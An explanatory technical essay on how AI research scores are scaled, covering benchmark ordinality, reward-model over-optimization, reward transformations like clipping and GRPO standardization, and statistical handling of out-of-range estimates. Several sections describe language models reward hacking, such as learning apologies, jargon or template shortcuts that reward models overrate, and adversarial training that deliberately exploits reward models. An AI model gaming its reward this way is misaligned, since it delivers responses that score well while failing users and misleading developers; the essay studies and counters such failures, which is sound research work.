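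The new threshold is also a ratio, with an earlier rate of progress as its denominator. Changing the period that counts as "before AI contributed much" would change the result even if AI's current contribution stayed the same. To say that one rate is twice another, Anthropic also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress.

### Are benchmark scales only ordinal?

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank models but don't measure how far apart they are. A small rise in a score might correspond to a huge gain in ability or to almost none. For example, a model that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would be transformative, and raising its success rate would matter much less than the first success. The essay concludes that we can't use scores to measure how fast AI is progressing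 or whether progress is speeding up.

Three successive models on the same test illustrate the problem:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Third | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7 |

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 87.5% on a test. Accuracy rises by 25 points and then by 12.5, so progress seems to be slowing. The error rate halves both times, which looks like steady progress. The number of right answers per wrong one rises by 2 and then by 4, so progress seems to be speeding up. All three measures rank the models the same way, and the test results alone give no reason to prefer one measure over another.

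Time horizons are an imperfect alternative to bounded scores. An hour is the same length everywhere on the scale, but the hours measure human effort, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human effort converts unevenly into difficulty for AI. He reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve where METR had assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to a straight line.

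Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing at a constant rate. The relationship between task length and difficulty also differs between kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software tasks. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, didn't predict whether models would succeed.

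The ordinal argument is convincing for general ability but weaker for quantities that matter in themselves. A model that gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts gives three times as many as one that does so for 1% of the same prompts. If a person has to spend an hour fixing each error, halving the error rate halves the work, so the developer has a reason to prefer the error rate to the other two scales in the example.

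A safety threshold doesn't necessarily need a scale with equal steps. If experts can identify a set of tasks that only a dangerous model could complete, evaluators need to know only whether a model can complete them. The choice of scale matters more for Anthropic's condition that progress be twice as fast, because checking it requires comparing rates of progress.

Benchmark scores can even fail to rank models correctly, so the argument is too favorable to benchmarks in this respect. Models of different ability tie when they reach the maximum score. METR's experiment with the short tasks also shows that a model can improve on some tasks, get worse on none, and still have its estimated time horizon drop from 12 hours to 9.

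## What does an unusually high reward score mean?

Unlike a benchmark score, a reward model's score usually has no maximum. Developers train language models to get higher rewards, so their responses can score far above ordinary ones. An unusually high reward may mean that a response is excellent, or that the reward model scored it incorrectly.

### How preferences become scores

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. It converts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt into a predicted preference:

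P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being the better one.

The formula depends only on this difference, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose ordinary responses score 5 on a maths prompt and 0 on a poetry prompt. A poem that scores 2 is then further above the ordinary score for its prompt than a maths answer that scores 6.

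Researchers often subtract the average reward of the starting model's responses from each reward, so that 0 means a typical response before training.

The difference between two scores does have a meaning, because each extra point multiplies the predicted odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred by about 2.7. A 10-point lead therefore implies odds of about 22,000 to 1. Such certainty is rarely justified. For example, the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for summaries and chat picked the preferred response in only 66% to 80% of test pairs.

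### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as rewards rise. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

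They then raised the proxy reward in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has a language model write n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the proxy's scores to train the language model, making high-scoring responses more likely. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

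Gao and colleagues described how far a model had moved from its start by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new and the original distribution of responses. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Two formulas fitted the average gold reward R, with the starting model at 0:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

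To find the best-of-n peak, set the slope of R, which is α − 2βd, to zero. This gives d = α/(2β), and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). (One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak, but that is its distance.) Halving β doubles both the distance and the height. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example:

| Responses (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
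| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

In this example, ten responses achieve 72% of the possible gain, and increasing the number to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. RL can move a model much further from its starting point, so large falls are a more practical concern in RL.

Larger proxies and more data gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

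These curves are averages, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses. It picked a wrong answer about a tornado from 100 responses, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, and a wrong answer about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model gave the pothole 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave the sponge, so the gold model was wrong too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out errors of this kind, where the gold labels differ from what people want.

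### Why more reward can mean less quality

Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose reward is 4 points above the mean then has an expected true quality 2 points above the mean. The expected improvement is smaller than the reward suggests, but responses with higher rewards are still better on average.

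Response quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as responses become less like its training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that length is always good. Training against it then produces ever longer answers, including some that are too long. Gao and colleagues think failures of this type cause most of the decline.

Gold reward doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every response, which ranks them all correctly and does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

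### Newer models and training methods

The pattern also appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the RL formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these results don't favour either formula.

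Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a given amount of optimization needs. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting point can't raise the limit, and over-optimization becomes a risk.

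They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward grew very slowly as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, ln M explained 99.0% and M itself only 57.1%. The first two fits are too close to settle the exact curve, but the returns clearly diminish. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

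Fresh data can also help by correcting the reward model during training. If developers split a run of total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model after each, the RL formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd ln k, so each added round contributes less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update corrected a simple reward model, but over-optimization always returned within 200 training steps.

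Rewards with a fixed range can go wrong too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a weaker AI judge considered satisfied, which can't exceed 100%. On a separate medical test, the weaker judge's score kept rising and reached 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. All of these scores were within their range, so only the comparison between judges revealed the problem.

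### An excellent response or an error?

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, show how bad a high-scoring response can be. They trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The table shows how often judges rated such a response worse than an ordinary one to which the attacked reward model had given a lower score:

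| Reward model attacked | Example of a weakness | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Gibberish within a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Independent graders can expose such errors, but they can disagree widely. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. Part of the gap may be because AI judges faced a stricter rule that required them to give the same verdict when the order of the responses was swapped.

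The trend in a grader's scores during training is more informative than the gap between its scores and the reward model's. Yang and colleagues point out that a grader that is always 20 points too strict would produce a constant gap, so its strictness could not explain why its scores fall while the reward model's rise. Grader errors that change as the responses change could still explain this, so the researchers also examined the responses and found template-like shortcuts.

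**Disagreement among reward models** is useful mainly when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.70 for responses designed to provoke disagreement but only −0.05 for ordinary responses, where disagreement was almost no guide to quality. Before measuring disagreement, researchers need to put the models' scores on a common scale, because the scores may differ only by an arbitrary constant.

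Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, using five separate fine-tuning runs for each of five pretraining runs. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more, picking different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. But even these shared some errors, such as giving high scores to wordy replies that didn't answer the question.

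*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites the limitation that correlations between pairs of graders don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three graders are each wrong half of the time, with no correlation between any two, they might all be wrong together in a quarter of cases or never.

**Human review** is the most direct test, but one person's judgment of one response isn't decisive. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), two members of the research team compared 200 pairs of responses. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs, and each agreed with an AI judge on about 75%. Their overall preference rates were much closer. They preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, and the AI judge preferred it in 68.5%. It is therefore better to have several people review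 a sample of high-scoring responses than to rely on one person's opinion of the most extreme case.

Developers can also find the cause by reading the responses. In one case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Fu and colleagues found a response to a request for presentation slides that was a meaningless string of technical and cosmic words. A developer who knows the pattern can remove the apologies or the jargon and score the response again. If the reward drops sharply while the useful content is unchanged, the high score was an error.

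Rewards can become unreliable well before they look extreme. Fu and colleagues converted rewards into the predicted probability that a response beats one from the starting model. Above about 0.8, this probability no longer tracked an AI judge's preferences well. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward only 1.4 points higher than that of the starting model's response.

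### Clipping, squashing and standardizing

Developers can limit the influence of extreme rewards by transforming them before training on them. Clipping replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, compresses high rewards gradually. Fu and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference response from the starting model before applying the sigmoid, which also removes the arbitrary constant.

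Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, standardizes rewards within a group of responses that the model writes to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose four responses lead the reference by 0, 2, 4 and 8 points, and the 8 is an error:

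| Response | Raw lead | Clipped at 3 | Sigmoid | Raw lead, standardized | Sigmoid, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.18 | −1.69 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.51 | 0.20 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| D (overrated) | 8 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.79 |

Standardized raw rewards reinforce D by far the most. Clipping makes the rewards for C and D equal, and the sigmoid makes them nearly equal. Neither can reverse the reward model's ranking to put C above D, so they only reduce the extra reward for exploiting the error.

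Standardizing after the sigmoid can undo some of this protection. If the four leads were 6, 7, 8 and 9, the sigmoid would turn them into values between 0.9975 and 0.9999. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would then spread them from −1.64 to 0.91, making the small differences look substantial.

Clipping has the opposite problem. With a ceiling of 3, all four responses would get the same reward, and subtracting the average would leave zero for each. *ExTra* (2026) proves that in GRPO the reward then has no effect on the model. If the developer also penalizes KL divergence, only that penalty affects the model, pulling it back towards its starting point. Training can't favour one response even if it is much better than the others, as may be the case with tied scores at a test's ceiling.

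Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens when an automatic checker gives each answer 0 or 1. If k of G answers are correct, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards:

√(k(G − k)) / G

If correct answers score 1 and incorrect ones 0, the standard deviation of the rewards for eight answers is 0.50 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct and 0 when all or none are. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that a group of G answers all get the same reward, and so give no signal, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.95. On Big-Math, which has more than 215,000 problems, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

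Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem affects training. Without the division, a group with one correct answer out of eight produces an update 44% as large as an evenly split group's. With the division, it is 66% as large. On Big-Math, very easy and very hard problems supplied 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it.

A method called DAPO discards groups that give no signal and samples new ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which extracts a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. When clipping gives good and bad responses the same reward, neither method distinguishes between them.

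### What the transformations achieved

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, an RL method in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. After one pass through the training prompts, an AI judge compared each version with the starting model, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
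| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Standardized by the running average and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference responses | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed here because its limits depended on the running average, so they rose along with the rewards. In a separate experiment, a fixed ceiling did reduce over-optimization. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum worked for one pass, but the win rate declined during a second pass, while it stayed high with the sigmoid.

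The table exaggerates what a careful developer would gain from the sigmoid, because it compares the models at a fixed point, after some had collapsed. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version reached during training. Its main benefit is that it keeps the model good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

The benefit was also smaller with GRPO. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic. GRPO's standardization may also contribute, since it restores differences that the sigmoid has compressed.

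### Changing the reward itself

To rank a good response above an overrated one, developers have to change the scores that the reward model assigns. One way is to combine several reward models cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. Several models can supply one. Suppose five of them score two responses:

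| Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 10, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | −0.6 |

The responses have the same average score, but the other two rules give a higher score to the one that the models agree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the average still led to over-optimization, while the two cautious rules did not. In RL, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on KL divergence. Without these rules, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

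Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data and examined the outputs, were less optimistic about combining reward models. It helped, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs, but the language models still learned habits that every reward model scored too highly. Coste and colleagues measured success with another reward model, which might miss such habits.

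Developers can also train the reward model on its own mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attack responses to the training data as examples of bad responses. Language models then improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined, but the method took about three times as much computing. Adding more attack responses made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to each other.

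Yang and colleagues instead changed the reward at every step by leaving out a random part of the judge's criteria, so that no single shortcut always raised the reward. For the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science questions. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, versus 21.5 without the change.

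## Should out-of-range scores be clipped, dropped, kept or redefined?

Clipping a reward can make training more stable, but clipping a published score changes the evidence that readers see. Researchers who get a score below 0 or above 1 can clip it to the nearest end of the range, drop it, keep it as it is, or redefine the measure. Suppose a training method has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of −0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.7 on five tasks:

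| Rule | Scores in the average | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.7 | 0.50 |
| Clip to the range 0 to 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.48 |
| Drop both extremes | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Drop scores below 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.7 | 0.78 |
| Drop scores above 1 | −0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.20 |

The first three averages are similar only because the two extreme scores lie about equally far outside the range. Dropping only the negative score results in almost four times as much reported recovery as dropping only the overshoot.

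### The bias from clipping

Suppose a component of a model has no effect, so its true score is 0, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of the measurements are negative, and they cancel the positive half. If the researcher replaces every negative value with 0, nothing cancels the positive half any more, and the average becomes

0.1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.04

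Taking more measurements doesn't remove the bias from clipping. An average of 100 clipped values has a standard error of about 0.006, so a result of 0.04 would be almost seven standard errors above zero and look like a clear effect. If the researcher instead averages the 100 raw values first and clips only the result, the bias is about 0.004. Clipping at 1 also causes bias, lowering the average of a component whose true score is 1 to about 0.96.

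Psychologists have the same problem with omega squared (ω²), an estimate of how much of the variation in a measurement comes from differences between groups. Because random variation alone makes groups differ a little, the formula subtracts the amount expected by chance:

ω² = (variation between groups − chance amount) / (total variation + error variance)

With four groups of five people and an error variance of 1, chance alone would produce an expected variation between groups of 3. If the observed variation between groups is only 2 and the total is 18, ω² is −1/19, or about −0.05. A true share of variation can't be negative, so researchers have usually reported such results as zero.

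Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, measured what this custom does. He simulated experiments with four groups, a million times for each combination of settings. When the groups truly accounted for 1% of the variation, the results were:

| Participants | Negative estimates | Average after setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | Almost 6 times the true value |
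| 40 | 54% | 3 times the true value |
| 80 | 49% | 1.9 times the true value |

An older estimate, eta squared, can't be negative because it skips the subtraction, but it overestimates even more. With four groups of five people and no true difference between the groups, it averages 3/19, or about 0.16.

Okada recommends reporting the negative number, even though zero may be the most plausible reading of a single result. This lets anyone who later combines many studies get the right average, and lets readers tell a true zero from a negative value that someone changed to zero. The case is even stronger for PGR, because a student model really can do worse than its supervisor.

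### Dropping and keeping

Dropping the negative measurements is worse than clipping them. With the same noise as before, the averages are:

| True score | Average with negatives clipped | Average with negatives dropped |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the component is harmful, but dropping out-of-range scores makes it look helpful. Both biases nearly disappear once the true score is two standard deviations above zero.

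It is safer to exclude tasks based only on the anchors, not on the score. For example, researchers could exclude every task on which the weak and strong models are less than five points apart, because PGR is unstable there. This still biases the selection somewhat, because some tasks pass due to a lucky run that raised the strong model's accuracy, and that luck also makes the student's recovery look smaller. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tasks with one set of test questions and computing PGR with another.

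Exclusion rules also depend on details that readers may not know. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the competition and the benchmark behind it, MIB, kept only model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy. In Mueller and colleagues' MIB tables, Llama-3.1-8B completes 71% of the "John and Mary" sentences correctly when it can produce any word, but 100% when it only has to rank the candidate names. The results include this combination, so the rule apparently used the second figure. That is reasonable, since faithfulness also compares only two answers, but readers couldn't tell from "75% accuracy" alone which models qualify.

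In another part of MIB, which tests whether researchers can locate a concept inside a model, Mueller and colleagues removed every example that the model got wrong. The results therefore describe how models succeed, and Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark to failures.

Researchers who keep every score can use the median instead of the average. In the five-task example, the median PGR is 0.5 and would stay the same if the overshoot were 17 instead of 1.7, while the average would rise to 3.56. But a median can also hide a failure, since it would still be 0.5 if the worst score were −6.

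### Impossible correlations

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether an impossible estimate signals sampling noise or a wrong model. One example comes from Charles Spearman's correction for measurement error, published in 1904. Errors in two tests usually make their correlation look weaker than it is. Spearman's formula compensates by using each test's reliability, the share of its variance that isn't measurement error:

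corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests correlate at 0.6 and have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.6 / √0.3, or about 1.10, even though no true correlation can exceed 1.

Noise alone can push a correlation above 1 when it is corrected for measurement error. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation that closely matched Spearman's assumptions, with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* recommends reporting values above 1 as 1.0, but its claim that they show the model's assumption of random measurement error is false is too strong.

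The assumptions behind Spearman's formula can also fail. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that the formula is right only if errors add to the true values and are uncorrelated between the tests. If people take both tests on the same day, for instance, tiredness may lower both scores. The observed correlation then includes some shared error, which the correction enlarges.

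An interval helps to separate the two explanations. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error (SE) that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities:

SE² = s² / (r₁r₂) + c² / (4r₁r₂) × (s₁² / r₁² + s₂² / r₂²)

Here c is the observed correlation, r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities, and s, s₁ and s₂ are their respective standard errors. If s is 0.06 and s₁ and s₂ are both 0.08, the corrected correlation of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.41. Noise alone could then explain why the estimate exceeds 1. If the whole interval lay above 1, the researcher would have good reason to doubt the assumptions.

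### Heywood cases

Factor analysis explains the correlations among several tests by a few underlying factors, such as general ability. The model splits each test's variance into a part the factors explain and an error variance. Sometimes the factors appear to explain more than 100% of a test's variance, which leaves a negative error variance. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. *Maximum Softly Penalized Likelihood in Factor Analysis* distinguishes exact Heywood cases, where the smallest error variance is zero, from "ultra-Heywood" cases, where at least one is negative.

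Suppose three tests have these correlations: vocabulary and reading 0.8, vocabulary and memory 0.7, reading and memory 0.5. If a single factor explains all three, its share of the variance in vocabulary is

0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.12

The error variance is therefore −0.12. Both explanations can account for this number:

- **Noise.** If the true correlation between reading and memory is 0.57, the share is 0.98, which is possible. In a sample of 100 people, an error of 0.07 in such a correlation is ordinary.
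- **A wrong model.** The vocabulary and reading tests may have something else in common, such as a strict time limit. If that adds 0.1 to their correlation, the factor accounts for only 0.7 of it, and the share is again 0.98.

More data would probably remove the negative variance in the first case but not in the second.

Heywood cases, such as negative variance estimates, can come from sampling noise or from a wrong model. In simulations, *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* found them mainly where factors were weakly related to the tests and samples were small, and about as often with a correct model as with a wrong one. But Kolenikov and Bollen (2012), in *Testing Negative Error Variances*, explain how a wrong model can produce a negative variance even in the whole population, where there is no sampling noise, and count this among the most important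 causes.

The software can also affect how often Heywood cases occur. *Algorithmic jingle jungle* compared versions of *principal axis factoring*, a standard way to fit these models, in the statistics programs R and SPSS. The choice of version usually made no difference to the frequency of Heywood cases, but in the most extreme comparison it changed that frequency by 92 percentage points. The structure of the data usually had a much larger effect.

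The absence of impossible values is weak evidence that a model is right. *Improper Solutions in Structural Equation Models* (Chen, Bollen and colleagues, 2001) found in simulations that models omitting more of the true relationships between factors and tests had fewer zero or negative error variances. Estimates were more biased in samples that had such variances. Discarding those samples, as the bifactor study did until it had 1,000 good solutions for each setting, therefore tends to make a method look more accurate than it is.

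### Tests for a negative variance

Kolenikov and Bollen compare several ways to test whether a negative variance is too far below zero to be noise. The simplest, a z-test, divides the estimate by its standard error. The usual standard error is valid only if the model is correct, which is in doubt here. The z-tests that worked best used standard errors from a bootstrap or from a "sandwich" formula, which doesn't rely on the model being correct. Another test that did well compares how well the model fits when the variance is fixed at zero and when it is free to vary.

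*Momentary PERMA*, a study of a questionnaire on well-being in daily life, shows how such a test works in practice. Three items had negative error variances:

| Item | Estimated error variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | −1.729 | 0.076 |
| M1 | −0.174 | 0.670 |
| A1 | −0.756 | 0.017 |

The most negative estimate wasn't significantly different from zero, but another less than half its size was. The evidence on A1 is borderline, because a standard correction for testing three items would lower the p-value threshold to 0.0167. In response, the researchers compared other model structures, which is more informative than setting the variance to zero.

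The same approach works for a PGR or a faithfulness score, but a value above 1 may need a different interpretation. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so a researcher who suspects noise may reasonably interpret an estimate above 1 as a correlation close to 1. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1, because 1 is only the score of the full model. In factor analysis, an interval wholly above 1 suggests that the model is wrong, but for a circuit it may be an accurate result.

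### Two goals in one score

Redefining a score makes sense when researchers have used it for two different purposes. Mueller and colleagues concluded that this had happened with faithfulness. Some researchers used it to test whether a circuit helps a model do well on a task. Others wanted to capture every component with a measurable effect, including those that hurt performance. Many studies mixed the two, for example by searching for both helpful and harmful components and then treating a higher score as better. A faithfulness of 1.5 is good for the first purpose and bad for the second, so no clipping rule could suit both.

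CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, serves the first purpose, and CMD, the area between the curve and the line at 1, serves the second. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections, then:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR and CMD are both integrals from k = 0 to k = 1. A curve at 0.5 over half the circuit sizes and at 1.5 over the other half has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0.5, because the shortfall and the overshoot cancel in CPR but add up in CMD. CPR never differs from 1 by more than the CMD of the same curve.

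Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and join the points with straight lines. This gives large circuits most of the weight, although interpretability researchers usually want small ones. The circuit with half of the connections counts for 40% of the total, while all circuits with 5% or less together count for about 7%. The last point is the full model, which always scores 1 and counts for 25%, so random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 instead of 0.

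Mueller and colleagues left both metrics unbounded to avoid losing information, but they also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, which let them use a bounded measure. This was the probability that a search method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and the best method reached 0.81, but activation patching of single connections scored 0.28, which shows that even a bounded measure can give a puzzling result, in this case one below chance. They suggest that activation patching may have scored low because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples.

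### Where the high CPR values come from

The CPR and CMD in MIB's results usually describe different circuits. Each search method gives every connection an importance score, which is positive if the connection supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the connections with the highest scores. For CMD, they ignore the sign and keep the largest. These are results from the "John and Mary" task:

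| Search method | Model | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG | Gemma-2-2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.08 | 0.01 |
| UGS | GPT-2 small | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Random | GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.75 |

EAP-IG, which estimates effects from gradients, found circuits in Gemma with a CPR of 3.20. Circuits built from the same method's scores, ignoring sign, had a CMD of 0.04, so their CPR must have been between 0.96 and 1.04. The threefold overshoot therefore depends on leaving out connections with negative scores, which is good evidence that negative components cause it.

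UGS learns which connections to keep in order to preserve the full model's output. Its importance scores are never negative, so both selection rules produce the same circuits, and its CPR is close to 1.

CPR values this large are hard to average across tasks. MIB's public leaderboard therefore adds a second average, taken after passing each value through a sigmoid to compress high values. The sigmoid can change which method ranks first. A method with CPRs of 3 and 0 on two tasks has a higher ordinary average than a method with 1.2 on both (1.5 compared with 1.2), but a lower average after the sigmoid (0.73 compared with 0.77). The leaderboard shows both averages, so readers can see when they rank methods differently.

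### The dispute over CMD

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly detecting negative components. A method that gives a negative component a large score will include it early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

An example with four components shows that this can happen. Suppose A adds 3 to the logit difference, B subtracts 2, and C and D add 1 each, so the full model has a difference of 3. The table gives the faithfulness after each component enters the circuit, with CPR and CMD as simple averages over the four sizes:

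| Order of entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (true sizes) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, C, B, D (B underestimated) | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| A, C, D, B (negative last) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

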